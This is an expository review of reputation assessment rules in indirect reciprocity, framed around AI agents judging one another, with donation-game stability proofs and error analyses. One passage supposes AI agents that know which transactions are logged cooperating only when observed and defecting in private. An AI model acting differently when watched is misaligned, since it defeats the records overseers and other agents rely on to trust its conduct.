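# Which reputation assessment rules AI agents should use to judge one another

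## The donation game and the four judgements an assessment rule must make

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation, in which third parties help agents with a good reputation and refuse those without one. It lets agents cooperate with strangers they will never meet again, provided that somebody observes how each agent behaves and judges that behaviour by some rule. Suppose agent B, which has cheated several others, asks agent A for help, and A refuses. Agent C sees the refusal and has to judge A. C could lower A's reputation because A did not help, or leave it unchanged because B deserved to be refused. Other agents will learn from C's judgement whether refusing to help a cheat would harm their own reputation.

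Researchers usually study such cases with the donation game. One agent, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. The donor cooperates if it pays and defects if it refuses, in which case neither agent gains or loses anything. An observer is any agent that judges the donor's choice. Here A is the donor, B is the recipient and C is an observer.

If the game happens only once, a self-interested donor refuses, since helping leaves it with −*c* and refusing leaves it with 0. Yet a population in which everyone helps does better than one in which nobody does. When all agents help, an agent that is donor and recipient equally often earns an average of (*b* − *c*)/2 per round. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, that is one point a round, compared with zero when nobody helps. But Marietta Leina (2024) points out in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity* that when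 everyone else always helps, any single agent gains by refusing, because it saves *c* each time without penalty.

Two agents that meet repeatedly can solve this because each can withhold help from a partner that withheld it before. This is direct reciprocity, and one of its conditions is a high chance of meeting again, according to Milinski (2016) in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. Strangers who meet only once cannot do this. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, therefore modelled indirect reciprocity, in which the same two individuals need never meet twice and the donor receives help from somebody else who knows what the donor did. Direct reciprocity needs only each individual's own memories, whereas indirect reciprocity builds on a group's collective memory, as *The evolution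 of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* puts it.

Marietta Leina's analysis shows how reputation changes a donor's payoffs. Suppose everyone starts in good standing and agents refuse to help anyone who has lost it. A donor that helps a recipient in good standing loses *c* now and can expect to gain (*b* − *c*)/2 in every later round. A donor that never helps loses nothing now and gets nothing afterwards. If every agent has a partner in every round and the game continues for another round with probability δ, helping gives the higher expected payoff when δ is greater than 2*c*/(*b* + *c*). For *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is one half. However, the calculation assumes that agents agree on who has lost good standing and for what.

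### Acting and judging

An agent in this game needs an action rule, which determines whom it helps given their reputations, and an assessment rule, which turns what a donor did into a good or bad reputation for that donor. Researchers call the pair a social norm, as in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025).

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists the four action rules possible when reputations are either good or bad and the donor looks only at the recipient's: help everyone, help nobody, help only the good, or help only the bad. An agent that helps only the good is a discriminator, and most of the theory concerns discriminators. A discriminator would refuse B, as A did. Whether the refusal harms A's reputation depends on C's assessment rule, and some assessment rules give a discriminator a bad reputation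 for following its own action rule.

Assessment rules differ in how much information they use. A first-order rule uses only the donor's action. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's previous reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) applies the first two kinds of rule to learning agents. In that paper, the assessment is a gossip signal about the donor, which depends either on the action alone or on the action and the recipient's reputation.

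Each extra input doubles the number of cases a rule must cover. A first-order rule covers two cases and a second-order rule four, which makes 16 possible second-order rules. A third-order rule covers eight, which makes 256. A donor that considers its own reputation as well as the recipient's has 16 possible action rules, so there are 4,096 norms, each combining a third-order assessment rule with an action rule. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) gives the same number of candidates for the search in which theorists found the "leading eight", a set of norms that can keep cooperation stable.

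Higher-order rules also need more information. A second-order rule is easy to apply if C already has an opinion of B, but if C has only a log of who helped whom, it must first work out whether B deserves a bad reputation. That depends on whether B's past refusals were justified, which depends on the reputations of the agents B refused, and so on back through the log. Milinski observes that one missing interaction can leave B's reputation unresolved. A simple count of helps and refusals hardly changes when a few entries are missing.

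### The four cells

A second-order rule must make four judgements, one for each combination of the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. The table gives these judgements for the four rules that recur throughout the literature, as set out in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024). Each entry is the reputation the donor receives.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
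|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The four rules have the same entries in the columns for a good recipient, where helping is good and refusing is bad. Yamamoto and colleagues call these judgements easy. Of the 16 possible second-order rules, only these four make both judgements. The other twelve include a rule that calls every donor good and one that calls every donor bad.

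The four rules differ only in the columns for a bad recipient. Each rule can therefore be identified by whether it assigns a good reputation for helping a bad recipient and whether it assigns one for refusing. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) writes these two verdicts as a pair of numbers, using 1 for good and 0 for bad and putting helping first. Image Scoring is (1,0), Simple Standing (1,1), Stern Judging (0,1) and Shunning (0,0). Image Scoring is the only first-order rule of the four, because it alone ignores the recipient's reputation.

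Agent A refused to help B, so C gives A a bad reputation if C uses Image Scoring or Shunning, and a good one if C uses Simple Standing or Stern Judging. If A had helped B, C would have given A a good reputation under Image Scoring or Simple Standing, and a bad one under Stern Judging or Shunning.

The argument for excusing A's refusal ("justified defection" in the literature, "justified refusal" here) is that reputation has no force unless somebody refuses to help defectors. Nowak and Sigmund saw this difficulty in their own scheme, where a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score. The argument against is that an observer that excuses some refusals must know which recipients are bad, and a donor that merely wants to save *c* gains a possible excuse.

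Whether to condemn A for helping B is less obvious. Help gives B, a defector, the benefit *b* that its reputation should have denied it, which weakens everyone's reason to keep a good name. But A has also given up some of its own payoff to help B, and condemning A discourages generosity as well as complicity. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) describes Simple Standing, under which observers condemn neither helping nor refusing a bad recipient, as the most generous rule in the family.

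The same cells determine how an agent with a bad reputation can recover. Under all four rules, it can do so by helping a good recipient. If the recipient is bad, Image Scoring restores the agent's good reputation only if it helps, Stern Judging only if it refuses, and Simple Standing in either case. Under Shunning, neither choice restores it, so the agent has to wait until it is the donor to a good recipient.

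### Where the rules came from

The economist Robert Sugden introduced standing in *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986). *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, quotes his version for two players who meet repeatedly. Both begin in good standing. A player loses it by defecting when the strategy calls for cooperation, and regains it by cooperating in one later round. A player in good standing keeps it if he defects against an opponent in bad standing.

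Sugden also applied the idea to mutual aid in a larger group, where his rule differs slightly from what researchers now call Simple Standing. In Marietta Leina's formal statement of his rule, a donor's reputation changes only when the recipient is in good standing. A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good under both rules, but a bad donor that does so stays bad under Sugden's rule and becomes good under Simple Standing. Sugden's rule is therefore third-order, since the observer has to know the donor's previous reputation. Leimar and Hammerstein proposed a further variant in 2001, in which a bad donor can regain good standing by helping any recipient, good or bad.

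Nowak and Sigmund introduced Image Scoring as a running tally. Every player started at zero, gained a point for each act of help and lost one for each refusal, and each donor helped only those whose score reached the donor's own threshold. For their mathematical analysis, the two reduced the score to two levels set by the player's last action as a donor, which is the version in the table. Tateishi and Imada (2026) recount in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* that theorists soon doubted Image Scoring could keep cooperation stable once agents make mistakes. Yamamoto and colleagues trace Stern Judging to Kandori (1992) and to Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), and Shunning to Takahashi and Mashima (2006).

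### Errors, and whose opinion counts

In a population of discriminators that all start with good reputations and never make a mistake, no agent refuses to donate, so none becomes bad and the columns on which the rules disagree never apply. Bad reputations arise because some agents really do defect and because of errors, so an agent labelled "bad" may not have cheated anyone.

An implementation error occurs when a donor means to help but fails to. An assessment error occurs when an observer gives the donor the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes. In models, assessment errors usually occur with a fixed probability μ. If the rule prescribes a good reputation with probability *R*, the donor actually gets one with probability (1 − μ)*R* + μ(1 − *R*). At μ = 0.02, the rate in Murase and Hilbe's simulations, a donor gets a good reputation 98% of the time when the rule prescribes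 one and 2% of the time when it prescribes a bad one. Murase and Hilbe cap μ at one half, because above that "good" and "bad" would swap meanings.

The damage an assessment error does depends on how many agents share it. Under public assessment, all agents hold the same opinion of each agent, so an error misleads everyone in the same way. Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinions. Murase and Hilbe represent these as an "image matrix", a grid with a row for each agent judging and a column for each agent judged. A population of 100 agents then has 9,900 opinions of others, compared with 100 under public assessment. Nowak and Sigmund had already described such a grid in 1998, for the case in which only a few onlookers see each encounter.

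Under a second-order rule with private assessment, A acts on its own opinion of B, but C judges A by C's opinion of B. If C has never heard of B's cheating, C sees A refuse a recipient in good standing, and under all four rules C marks A down.

### What it means for a norm to be stable

A norm is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, its followers earn more than any rare deviant. The idea applies wherever strategies that earn more become more common, whether through reproduction, imitation or operators copying their most profitable agents.

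The deviant must do strictly worse, as Glynatsi and colleagues require, because deviants that do equally well can become common by chance. In FAO's example, a newcomer that cooperates unconditionally earns just as much as the rest of a population of conditional cooperators when everyone cooperates.

Under public assessment, a single agent cannot change the shared verdicts, so Glynatsi and colleagues need only consider deviants that act differently. Under private assessment, an agent can also judge differently, so a norm must also withstand newcomers that use other assessment rules.

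Stability does not guarantee cooperation. A population of defectors is also stable, because an agent that helps loses *c* and never receives help in return. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore ask separately whether a norm is "self-cooperative", meaning that nearly everyone cooperates when all agents follow it and errors are rare. FAO also distinguishes stability from viability, the ability of a strategy to spread when almost everyone else defects. A norm that is stable once common may still fail to spread among defectors.

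## Mathematical results when all agents share one reputation record

A discriminator that helps a good recipient gives up *c* now for a reputation that may bring it help later. When all agents share one reputation record, the value of that reputation can be calculated exactly. Glynatsi and colleagues did so for every second-order and third-order rule, at any error rate. They assumed a very large population whose members meet at random and each play so many rounds that the share of agents with good reputations settles at a steady level. The argument for second-order rules is short.

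### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose two agents in a population of discriminators differ only in that one has a good reputation and the other a bad one. In each round, an agent is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. If both are recipients next, the one with the good reputation receives *b* and the other receives nothing. Both keep their reputations, because observers judge only donors. If both are donors next, they treat a given recipient the same way, because a discriminator considers only the recipient's reputation. Observers then give both the same new reputation, because a second-order rule ignores the donor's old one. From then on, the two have the same expected payoffs.

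Let *V* be the expected total by which the good agent out-earns the bad one. With probability one half, the good agent gains *b* and keeps its advantage, and with probability one half, the advantage disappears. So *V* = ½(*b* + *V*), which gives *V* = *b*. On average, an agent is a recipient once between turns as donor, so a good reputation brings the benefit *b* once before a new assessment replaces it.

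Let *g* be the donor's chance of a good reputation after helping minus the chance after refusing. A donor who helps gives up *c* and gains an expected *g* × *b*, so helping is worthwhile only if *g* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, *g* must be greater than 1/3.

Glynatsi and colleagues' main theorem is that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if, by this comparison, the action it prescribes is strictly better in every situation a donor can face. Discriminators under a second-order rule face two situations, so *g* must be above *c*/*b* when the recipient is good and below *c*/*b* when the recipient is bad. Universal defection passes the same test under any assessment rule, because *V* is zero when nobody helps.

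### The four rules under this test

Suppose the only errors are assessment errors, which observers make with probability μ. Then *g* is (1 − μ) − μ, or 1 − 2μ, wherever helping counts as good and refusing counts as bad under a rule, and zero wherever both count the same. The table applies this to the four rules. The last column gives the share of agents with a good reputation when everyone is a discriminator.

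| Assessment rule | *g* with a good recipient | *g* with a bad recipient | Can discriminators be stable? | Share of good reputations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 1 − 2μ | 1 − 2μ | No | 1/2 |
| Simple Standing | 1 − 2μ | 0 | Yes | 1 − μ |
| Stern Judging | 1 − 2μ | −(1 − 2μ) | Yes | 1 − μ |
| Shunning | 1 − 2μ | 0 | Yes | 1/2 |

With a good recipient, all four rules pass as long as *b*/*c* is above 1/(1 − 2μ), which is about 1.04 when μ is 2%. Image Scoring fails with a bad recipient, because helping one improves the donor's reputation just as much as helping a good one. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and μ = 2%, a discriminator that refuses a bad recipient saves 1 point but loses 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 points of expected help, so it would earn more by helping everyone.

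Unconditional helpers therefore spread among discriminators. In the two-strategy model of *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, with the environment set so that agents play the ordinary donation game, the two types reach a balance. If *b* = 3, *c* = 1, and assessment errors and failed attempts to help each occur 2% of the time, discriminators settle at about 35% of the population. At that point, so few agents check reputations that the benefit of a good reputation only equals the payoff an agent gives up by helping. An agent that never helps earns as much as one that always does, so defectors can increase by chance.

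Every first-order rule has this problem because it ignores the recipient, so *g* must be the same for good and bad recipients and cannot be both above and below *c*/*b*. At best, a first-order rule can set *g* equal to *c*/*b*. Generous Scoring does this by counting every act of help as good and a refusal as good with probability 1 − *c*/[(1 − 2μ)*b*], about 65% in the example. Helping and refusing then give the same payoff in every situation. Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms "equalizers" and point out that they are not evolutionarily stable, since an agent loses nothing by deviating.

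An earlier analysis, *A tale of two defectors*, confirmed theorists' doubts about Image Scoring and showed that cooperation based on standing is stable despite errors. Image Scoring fails in the two-player donation game. For a game where players can contribute to a group project, however, *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions* found steady states under Image Scoring in which more than (*s* − 1)/*s* of the players contribute, where *s* is the group size. For groups of four, that is more than three quarters.

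Shunning passes the stability test but still gives poor results. A donor that meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so its chance of getting a good reputation equals its chance of meeting a good recipient. Without errors, the share of good reputations in the population would stay constant. Assessment errors turn good reputations bad and bad ones good at the same rate, and even rare errors bring the share to one half. Discriminators then refuse half of all recipients. The stability test cannot detect this because it depends only on the difference between two verdicts, not on how many agents have good reputations.

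Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a discriminator is judged good whether it helps a good recipient or refuses a bad one. Only an assessment error can give it a bad reputation, so at an error rate of μ = 2%, about 98% of agents are good at any time. These calculations agree with the broad consensus in the literature. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, that consensus is that Stern Judging promotes the most cooperation of the second-order rules, with Simple Standing close behind, while Shunning and Image Scoring generally cannot support cooperation rates above 50%.

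### The leading eight

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 third-order norms. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* reports that only eight sustained cooperation against both unconditional defectors and rare agents with any other action rule. The average payoff under these eight norms stays close to the maximum of *b* − *c* per game, even when agents make mistakes in helping and reporting, and even when *b* is only slightly larger than *c*.

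Glynatsi and colleagues describe four principles that the leading eight rules share. Under "maintenance of cooperation", good donors help good recipients and thereby stay good. Under "identification of defectors", a donor who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad. Under "justified punishment", a good donor may refuse to help a bad recipient and remain good. Under "apology and forgiveness", a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

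These principles leave three verdicts open. Each can be good or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible norms. The table shows the three verdicts under each norm and the action the norm prescribes when a bad donor meets a bad recipient.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
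|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The last column follows from the stability test. A donor loses *c* by helping a bad recipient, so a bad donor should help one only under rules where helping restores its reputation and refusing does not. L1 and L2 meet this condition.

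Of the rules in the table, only Simple Standing and Stern Judging are second-order, meaning that they give good and bad donors the same verdicts. L1 corresponds to Leimar and Hammerstein's variant of standing, and L7 to the formal version of Sugden's rule. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017) named L7 Staying in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* and described it as abstaining from assessment when the recipient is bad. They proposed it because researchers had not settled how to judge donors who refuse to help bad recipients.

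A further sixteen norms, the "secondary sixteen", also combine stability with full cooperation, but they need a larger benefit. Under these norms, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and thereby becomes good again at no loss to itself, while a donor that is already good has to give up *c* to help. That reduces the value of a good reputation from *b* to *b* − *c*. Helping a good recipient is then worthwhile only if *b* − *c* is greater than *c*, so *b* must exceed 2*c*. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) had already derived this condition for very rare errors. With *c* = 1, the sixteen are stable at *b* = 3 but not at *b* = 1.5, where the leading eight are still stable.

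### Why observers must excuse justified refusals

When errors are rare and each verdict is certain, the leading eight and the secondary sixteen are the only third-order norms that are both stable and fully cooperative. All 24 require a good donor to refuse a bad recipient and count that refusal as good. Half of them also let a good donor help a bad recipient without losing its reputation. So if agents share one record and want nearly everyone to cooperate, observers have to excuse justified refusals, but they can judge help for a bad recipient either way.

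Good donors must refuse bad recipients, since a bad reputation would otherwise have no consequences. Observers must let donors keep their good reputations after these refusals, because bad reputations can spread. Suppose nearly everyone is good and an error gives one agent a bad reputation. When that agent is a recipient, the donor that refuses it will either stay good or become bad too. The bad agent can recover when it is a donor. Bad reputations die out only if agents recover faster than refusals create new bad reputations. This means that the chance that a good donor stays good after meeting a bad recipient and the chance that a bad donor becomes good after meeting a good one must add up to more than 1. If the rule is deterministic, each chance is either 0 or 1, so both must be 1. Shunning fails this condition because every donor that meets a bad recipient becomes bad.

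When verdicts are probabilistic, observers need not excuse every justified refusal. If observers using Stern Judging excuse only half of all refusals to help bad recipients, and 2% of assessments are errors, the equation for the share of good reputations still gives about 96%, compared with 98% when they excuse every refusal. Observers who always approve of helping bad recipients must excuse more refusals, at least about 65% when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. Below that, helping a bad recipient would raise the donor's chance of a good reputation by more than 33 percentage points, and discriminators would be tempted to help bad recipients, as they are under Image Scoring. The same calculation gives cooperation levels for any observer whose verdicts vary from case to case, including language models.

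*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds a similar pattern when agents interact in groups. It identifies 128 norms that sustain stable cooperation. Under all of them, a good player contributes if everyone in the group is good and does not contribute if one member is bad. These norms share five of the twelve verdicts an observer must make, and the other seven can take any value.

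### How much error the norms can tolerate

Real records contain more than assessment errors. A donor may intend to help and fail, with probability μₑ. An observer may also mistake a refusal for help, with probability ε, and defectors have an obvious interest in causing such mistakes. Glynatsi and colleagues give the threshold for Stern Judging when all three errors occur:

*b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)]

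Each factor reduces *g*, the reputational gain from choosing to help a good recipient. Assessment errors reduce it to 1 − 2μ, as before. Misperception multiplies it by 1 − ε, because some refusals receive the verdict for helping. Failed help multiplies it by 1 − μₑ, because some donors that meant to help receive the verdict for refusing. Failed help also reduces the expected cost of choosing to help and the value of a good reputation by the same proportion, so those two effects cancel.

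If all three errors occur 5% of the time, the product in the denominator is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.81, so *b*/*c* must exceed about 1.23. The threshold rises to about 1.54 if each error rate is 10%, and to about 2.60 if each is 20%. Cooperation with a *b*/*c* of 3 would survive even at 20%, but with a *b*/*c* of 1.5 it would already fail at 10%.

Errors also reduce the share of agents with a good reputation. With each error rate at 5%, the equations give a share of about 91% under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and about 35% under Shunning. The share under Shunning is below half because good agents get a bad reputation when their attempts to help fail, and no error of equal size offsets this by giving bad agents a good one.

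Simple Standing has the same threshold as Stern Judging because the threshold comes from the choice a donor makes with a good recipient, where the two rules agree. Staying tolerates more error than either, and Glynatsi and colleagues found that it has the widest range of stability among the leading eight. Under Staying, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient remains bad, so bad reputations last longer and agents have more reason to avoid them. With all errors at 5%, their formula gives Staying a threshold of about 1.12.

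### Why evolutionary simulations favoured Stern Judging

Stability alone gives no reason to prefer Stern Judging, but the rule has done better than the alternatives in many evolutionary simulations. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) simulated 64 tribes of 64 agents with public reputations. Each tribe had one third-order assessment rule, and its agents copied the action rules of successful members. From time to time two tribes came into conflict. The tribe with higher payoffs tended to win, and the loser's assessment rule shifted towards the winner's, one verdict at a time. The paper reports 500 runs of 10,000 generations for each value of *b*.

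Stern Judging emerged at every value of *b* that Pacheco and colleagues report, whichever form of conflict they used. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter, one choice makes the donor good and the other makes it bad, so a single choice is enough to restore or lose a good reputation. When they tested rules one at a time, Stern Judging also performed better than standing, Simple Standing and Image Scoring over a wide range of benefits, with Image Scoring far behind.

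Glynatsi and colleagues offer a different explanation, starting from the fact that Stern Judging and Simple Standing have the same threshold. They compared the payoff of agents that follow each norm with the average payoff of deviants using each of the 15 other action rules. Error rates were 10%, and helpers gave up either 20% or 60% of what the recipient gained. In both cases, deviants lost more under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

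With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and μ = 2%, a donor that helps a bad recipient loses 1 point under Simple Standing and 3.88 points under Stern Judging. The extra 2.88 points are the expected future help it gives up because Stern Judging rates donors bad for helping bad recipients. Unconditional helpers are therefore much worse off under Stern Judging. This matters because defectors can easily exploit a population with many unconditional helpers and few discriminators.

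The tribal simulations favour Stern Judging, but they assume that everyone in a tribe uses the same assessment rule and that one observer's verdict reaches the whole tribe without distortion. Competition between tribes also selects rules for their effect on average payoffs. This is a reasonable model of rival platforms that each set their own rule, but a poor model of agents that each choose how to judge. Pacheco and colleagues themselves describe the verdict-by-verdict copying of rules as artificial. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found that the norms that best promote cooperation vary with population size.

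### When some reputations are unknown

An agent new to a network has no record, and an old record may no longer be available. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, distinguish two ways information can be missing and show that they have very different effects.

In the simpler case, observers see only some of a donor's actions, and the donor's reputation stays the same when nobody sees what it did. This does not affect stability. If observers see one action in ten, each action is one-tenth as likely to change the donor's reputation. But a reputation also lasts ten times as long, so it is worth 10*b* instead of *b*, and the two effects cancel. The result depends on agents staying long enough to benefit. An agent that expects to leave before anyone judges it again has little reason to repair a bad reputation.

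Cooperation is harder to sustain when the donor and the observers know a recipient's reputation only with probability *q* and otherwise treat it as "unknown". A good reputation helps its owner only when others know it, so its value falls from *b* to *qb*, and cooperation is stable only if *q* is greater than *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, agents must know more than a third of the reputations they need. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, found this condition by testing every combination of second-order rule and action rule that includes an unknown category.

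In both papers, full cooperation requires donors to help unknown recipients. Kim and Murase compare this to the legal principle of "innocent until proven guilty". If the donor and the observers always have the same information, observers must also count help for an unknown recipient as good and refusal as bad. Nakamura and Masuda call such norms "suspicious" because an observer assumes that a donor who refuses an unknown recipient is a defector.

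The suspicion causes trouble when a donor knows more about a recipient than an observer does. The donor may rightly refuse to help a defector, but get a bad reputation from an observer who has no information about the recipient. Nakamura and Masuda modelled this case by letting donors and observers know reputations independently of each other. Seven norms then supported cooperation. Four were suspicious and three were "trustful", meaning that observers approve of a donor whether or not it helps an unknown recipient. Three of the suspicious norms sustained cooperation when agents knew relatively few reputations, while the trustful norms were relatively efficient. Designers of a reputation system for agents would face the same trade-off when deciding how to judge conduct towards newcomers.

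Unknown reputations also weaken the case against Shunning. A donor that has become bad can recover by helping an unknown recipient, so bad reputations no longer perpetuate themselves. With 2% assessment errors, Kim and Murase's equation predicts that half of all agents have a good reputation under Shunning when every reputation is known, and about 85% do when one in ten is unknown. The latter share approaches 100% as errors become very rare. The requirement to excuse justified refusals therefore holds strictly only when agents know every reputation.

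Kim and Murase also let donors punish bad recipients, giving up α of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's by β. A bad reputation then lowers its owner's payoff further, and cooperation can be stable when *q*(*b* + β) is greater than both *c* and α. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, agents need to know only one reputation in seven, compared with one in three without punishment. Punishment works here because nearly every agent has a good reputation, so donors seldom have to use it. If assessment errors or failed attempts to help were frequent, donors would punish so many agents that the average payoff could fall below that of a population of defectors.

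A similar condition applies to agents that learn from their payoffs. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), such agents treat recipients of unknown reputation as good, and they learn to cooperate under Image Scoring if γ*q* is greater than *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight an agent gives to future payoffs. But the simulated agents always refuse bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones, so they never have to choose how to treat bad recipients, which is the choice that makes Image Scoring unstable. When nearly all reputations are known, each of the leading eight strategies can persist under its own assessment rule if γ is greater than *c*/*b*.

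### Assumptions behind the shared-record results

The stability proofs start from a population in which everyone already follows the norm and introduce one kind of deviant at a time. Mixtures of several norms, which Glynatsi and colleagues leave to future work, can behave quite differently. In *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, simulated agents used 16 assessment rules side by side. The most common rule usually changed from Shunning to Stern Judging and then to more tolerant rules such as standing. When agents made errors, the population still moved from strict to tolerant rules but passed through Stern Judging less often. A rule that helps cooperation become established may therefore differ from the one that later prevails.

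The basic model also gives every action the same chance of affecting the donor's reputation. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, studied agents that can tell when others are likely to see them. "Hypocritical" agents in their model cooperate in public and defect in private. AI agents that know which of their transactions are logged could do the same, and a rule for judging recorded actions would not detect their unrecorded defections.

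Most of the proofs allow only two reputations. Adding a third makes the problem much larger, though it seems to preserve the main pattern. In *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, Murase, Kim and Baek (2022) used a supercomputer to examine more than thirty billion possibilities with good, neutral and bad reputations. They found four rules that successful norms must satisfy and could treat the leading eight as a special case. A few of the successful norms, however, behaved in counter-intuitive ways. Five-star ratings and continuous scores are even further from the cases theorists have solved exactly.

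In these models, no deviant agent can change the shared verdicts, so the proofs do not cover agents that lie about what they saw, erase a bad record or return under a new name. The models with unknown reputations also assume that every agent is equally likely to be unknown. A defector that could choose to be unknown would receive help from every discriminator it met.

The most important assumption in the proofs is that the donor and the observers agree on the recipient's reputation. When each agent keeps its own opinions, observers fail to recognise some justified refusals, and Stern Judging in particular can no longer sustain cooperation.

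## Mathematical results when each agent keeps its own opinion

Suppose 100 discriminators all regard one another as good. Agent B helps another agent, and every observer judges B correctly except C, which misreads the act and marks B as bad. Under private assessment nobody corrects C, and the other agents go on regarding B as good. The table shows the effects of this mistake over four later encounters in which nobody makes another mistake.

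| Next encounter | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helps B | C alone marks A bad | All mark A good | All mark A good |
| D helps A | C alone marks D bad | All mark D good | All mark D good |
| C refuses B | The others mark C bad | The others mark C bad | The others mark C bad |
| E refuses C | The others mark E good | The others mark E good | The others mark E bad |

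Under Stern Judging, C's mistake about B leads to a mistake about A, because C sees A help an agent that C considers bad. When D helps A, C misjudges D too. C would also have disagreed with the others if A had refused to help B, because C would have judged A good and everyone else would have judged A bad. Two observers that disagree about a recipient will therefore disagree about the donor whatever the donor does.

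C corrects its opinion of B only when B next deals with an agent that C and the others agree about. Agents are donors about as often as they are recipients, so old disagreements disappear about as fast as dealings with recipients they disagree about create new ones, and each new misreading adds to the total number of disagreements.

Under Simple Standing, helping is always good, so C's opinion of B does not affect its opinion of A. The mistake matters only if C itself meets B. C then refuses to help B, whom everyone else regards as good. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* illustrates this with a group of three. The others now all regard C as bad, so E can refuse C without losing its own good name, and C recovers by helping the next good recipient it meets.

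Image Scoring creates no disagreement either, but it spreads bad reputations through a population. E becomes bad for refusing C, the next agent to refuse E becomes bad too, and so on, even though each agent that condemns a refusal would have refused as well. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) describes this process.

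### How far disagreement spreads

Uchida and Sasaki modeled Stern Judging in a very large population where a fraction *q* of agents observes each act and each observer independently makes an assessment error with probability μ. They proved that exactly half of all opinions end up good, whatever the values of *q* and μ, unless everyone observes every act and nobody ever misjudges. Missed observations produce this result even without errors, because an agent that did not see an act keeps an outdated opinion of the donor.

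They also simulated 100 agents that began with good opinions of one another, with *q* = 0.99 and μ = 0.01. After 50 updates the agents still mostly agreed about who was good. After 5,000 updates, or about 50 acts per agent, the image matrix looked random.

A lower error rate does not prevent this, as a short calculation shows. Let *d* be the chance that two observers disagree about a randomly chosen agent, and let *x* be the chance that exactly one of them errs when both judge the same act. Under Stern Judging, they disagree about a donor if they already disagreed about the recipient and neither or both err, or if they agreed about the recipient and exactly one errs. So *d* settles where *d* = *d*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *d*)*x*, and the only solution is one half for any *x* above zero.

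The error rate determines only how long this takes. If everyone sees every act and μ is 2%, two observers who start in full agreement will disagree on 27% of agents after each agent has acted ten times on average, and on about 45% after thirty. A short trial could therefore make Stern Judging look much better than it is in the long run.

Even if the average is one half, nearly everybody could trust some agents while nobody trusts others. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) calculates each agent's "goodness", the share of the population that regards it as good. In the model, everyone sees every act but judges it independently. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 2% and no errors in acting, and compares the results with those for a shared record.

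| Assessment rule | Good opinions, shared record | Good opinions, private assessment | Chance that two observers disagree about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Simple Standing | 98% | 96% | 4% |
| Stern Judging | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 2% | 4% |

Under Stern Judging, every agent has a goodness of about one half, so no agent stands out as good or bad. Under Image Scoring, half the agents are each seen as good by 98% of the population, and the other half by only 2%. The share of good agents stays at one half because assessment errors in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model also turn bad reputations into good ones. On its own, Uchida and Sasaki's chain of refusals would eventually make everyone bad. Under Shunning, observers agree that nearly everyone is bad.

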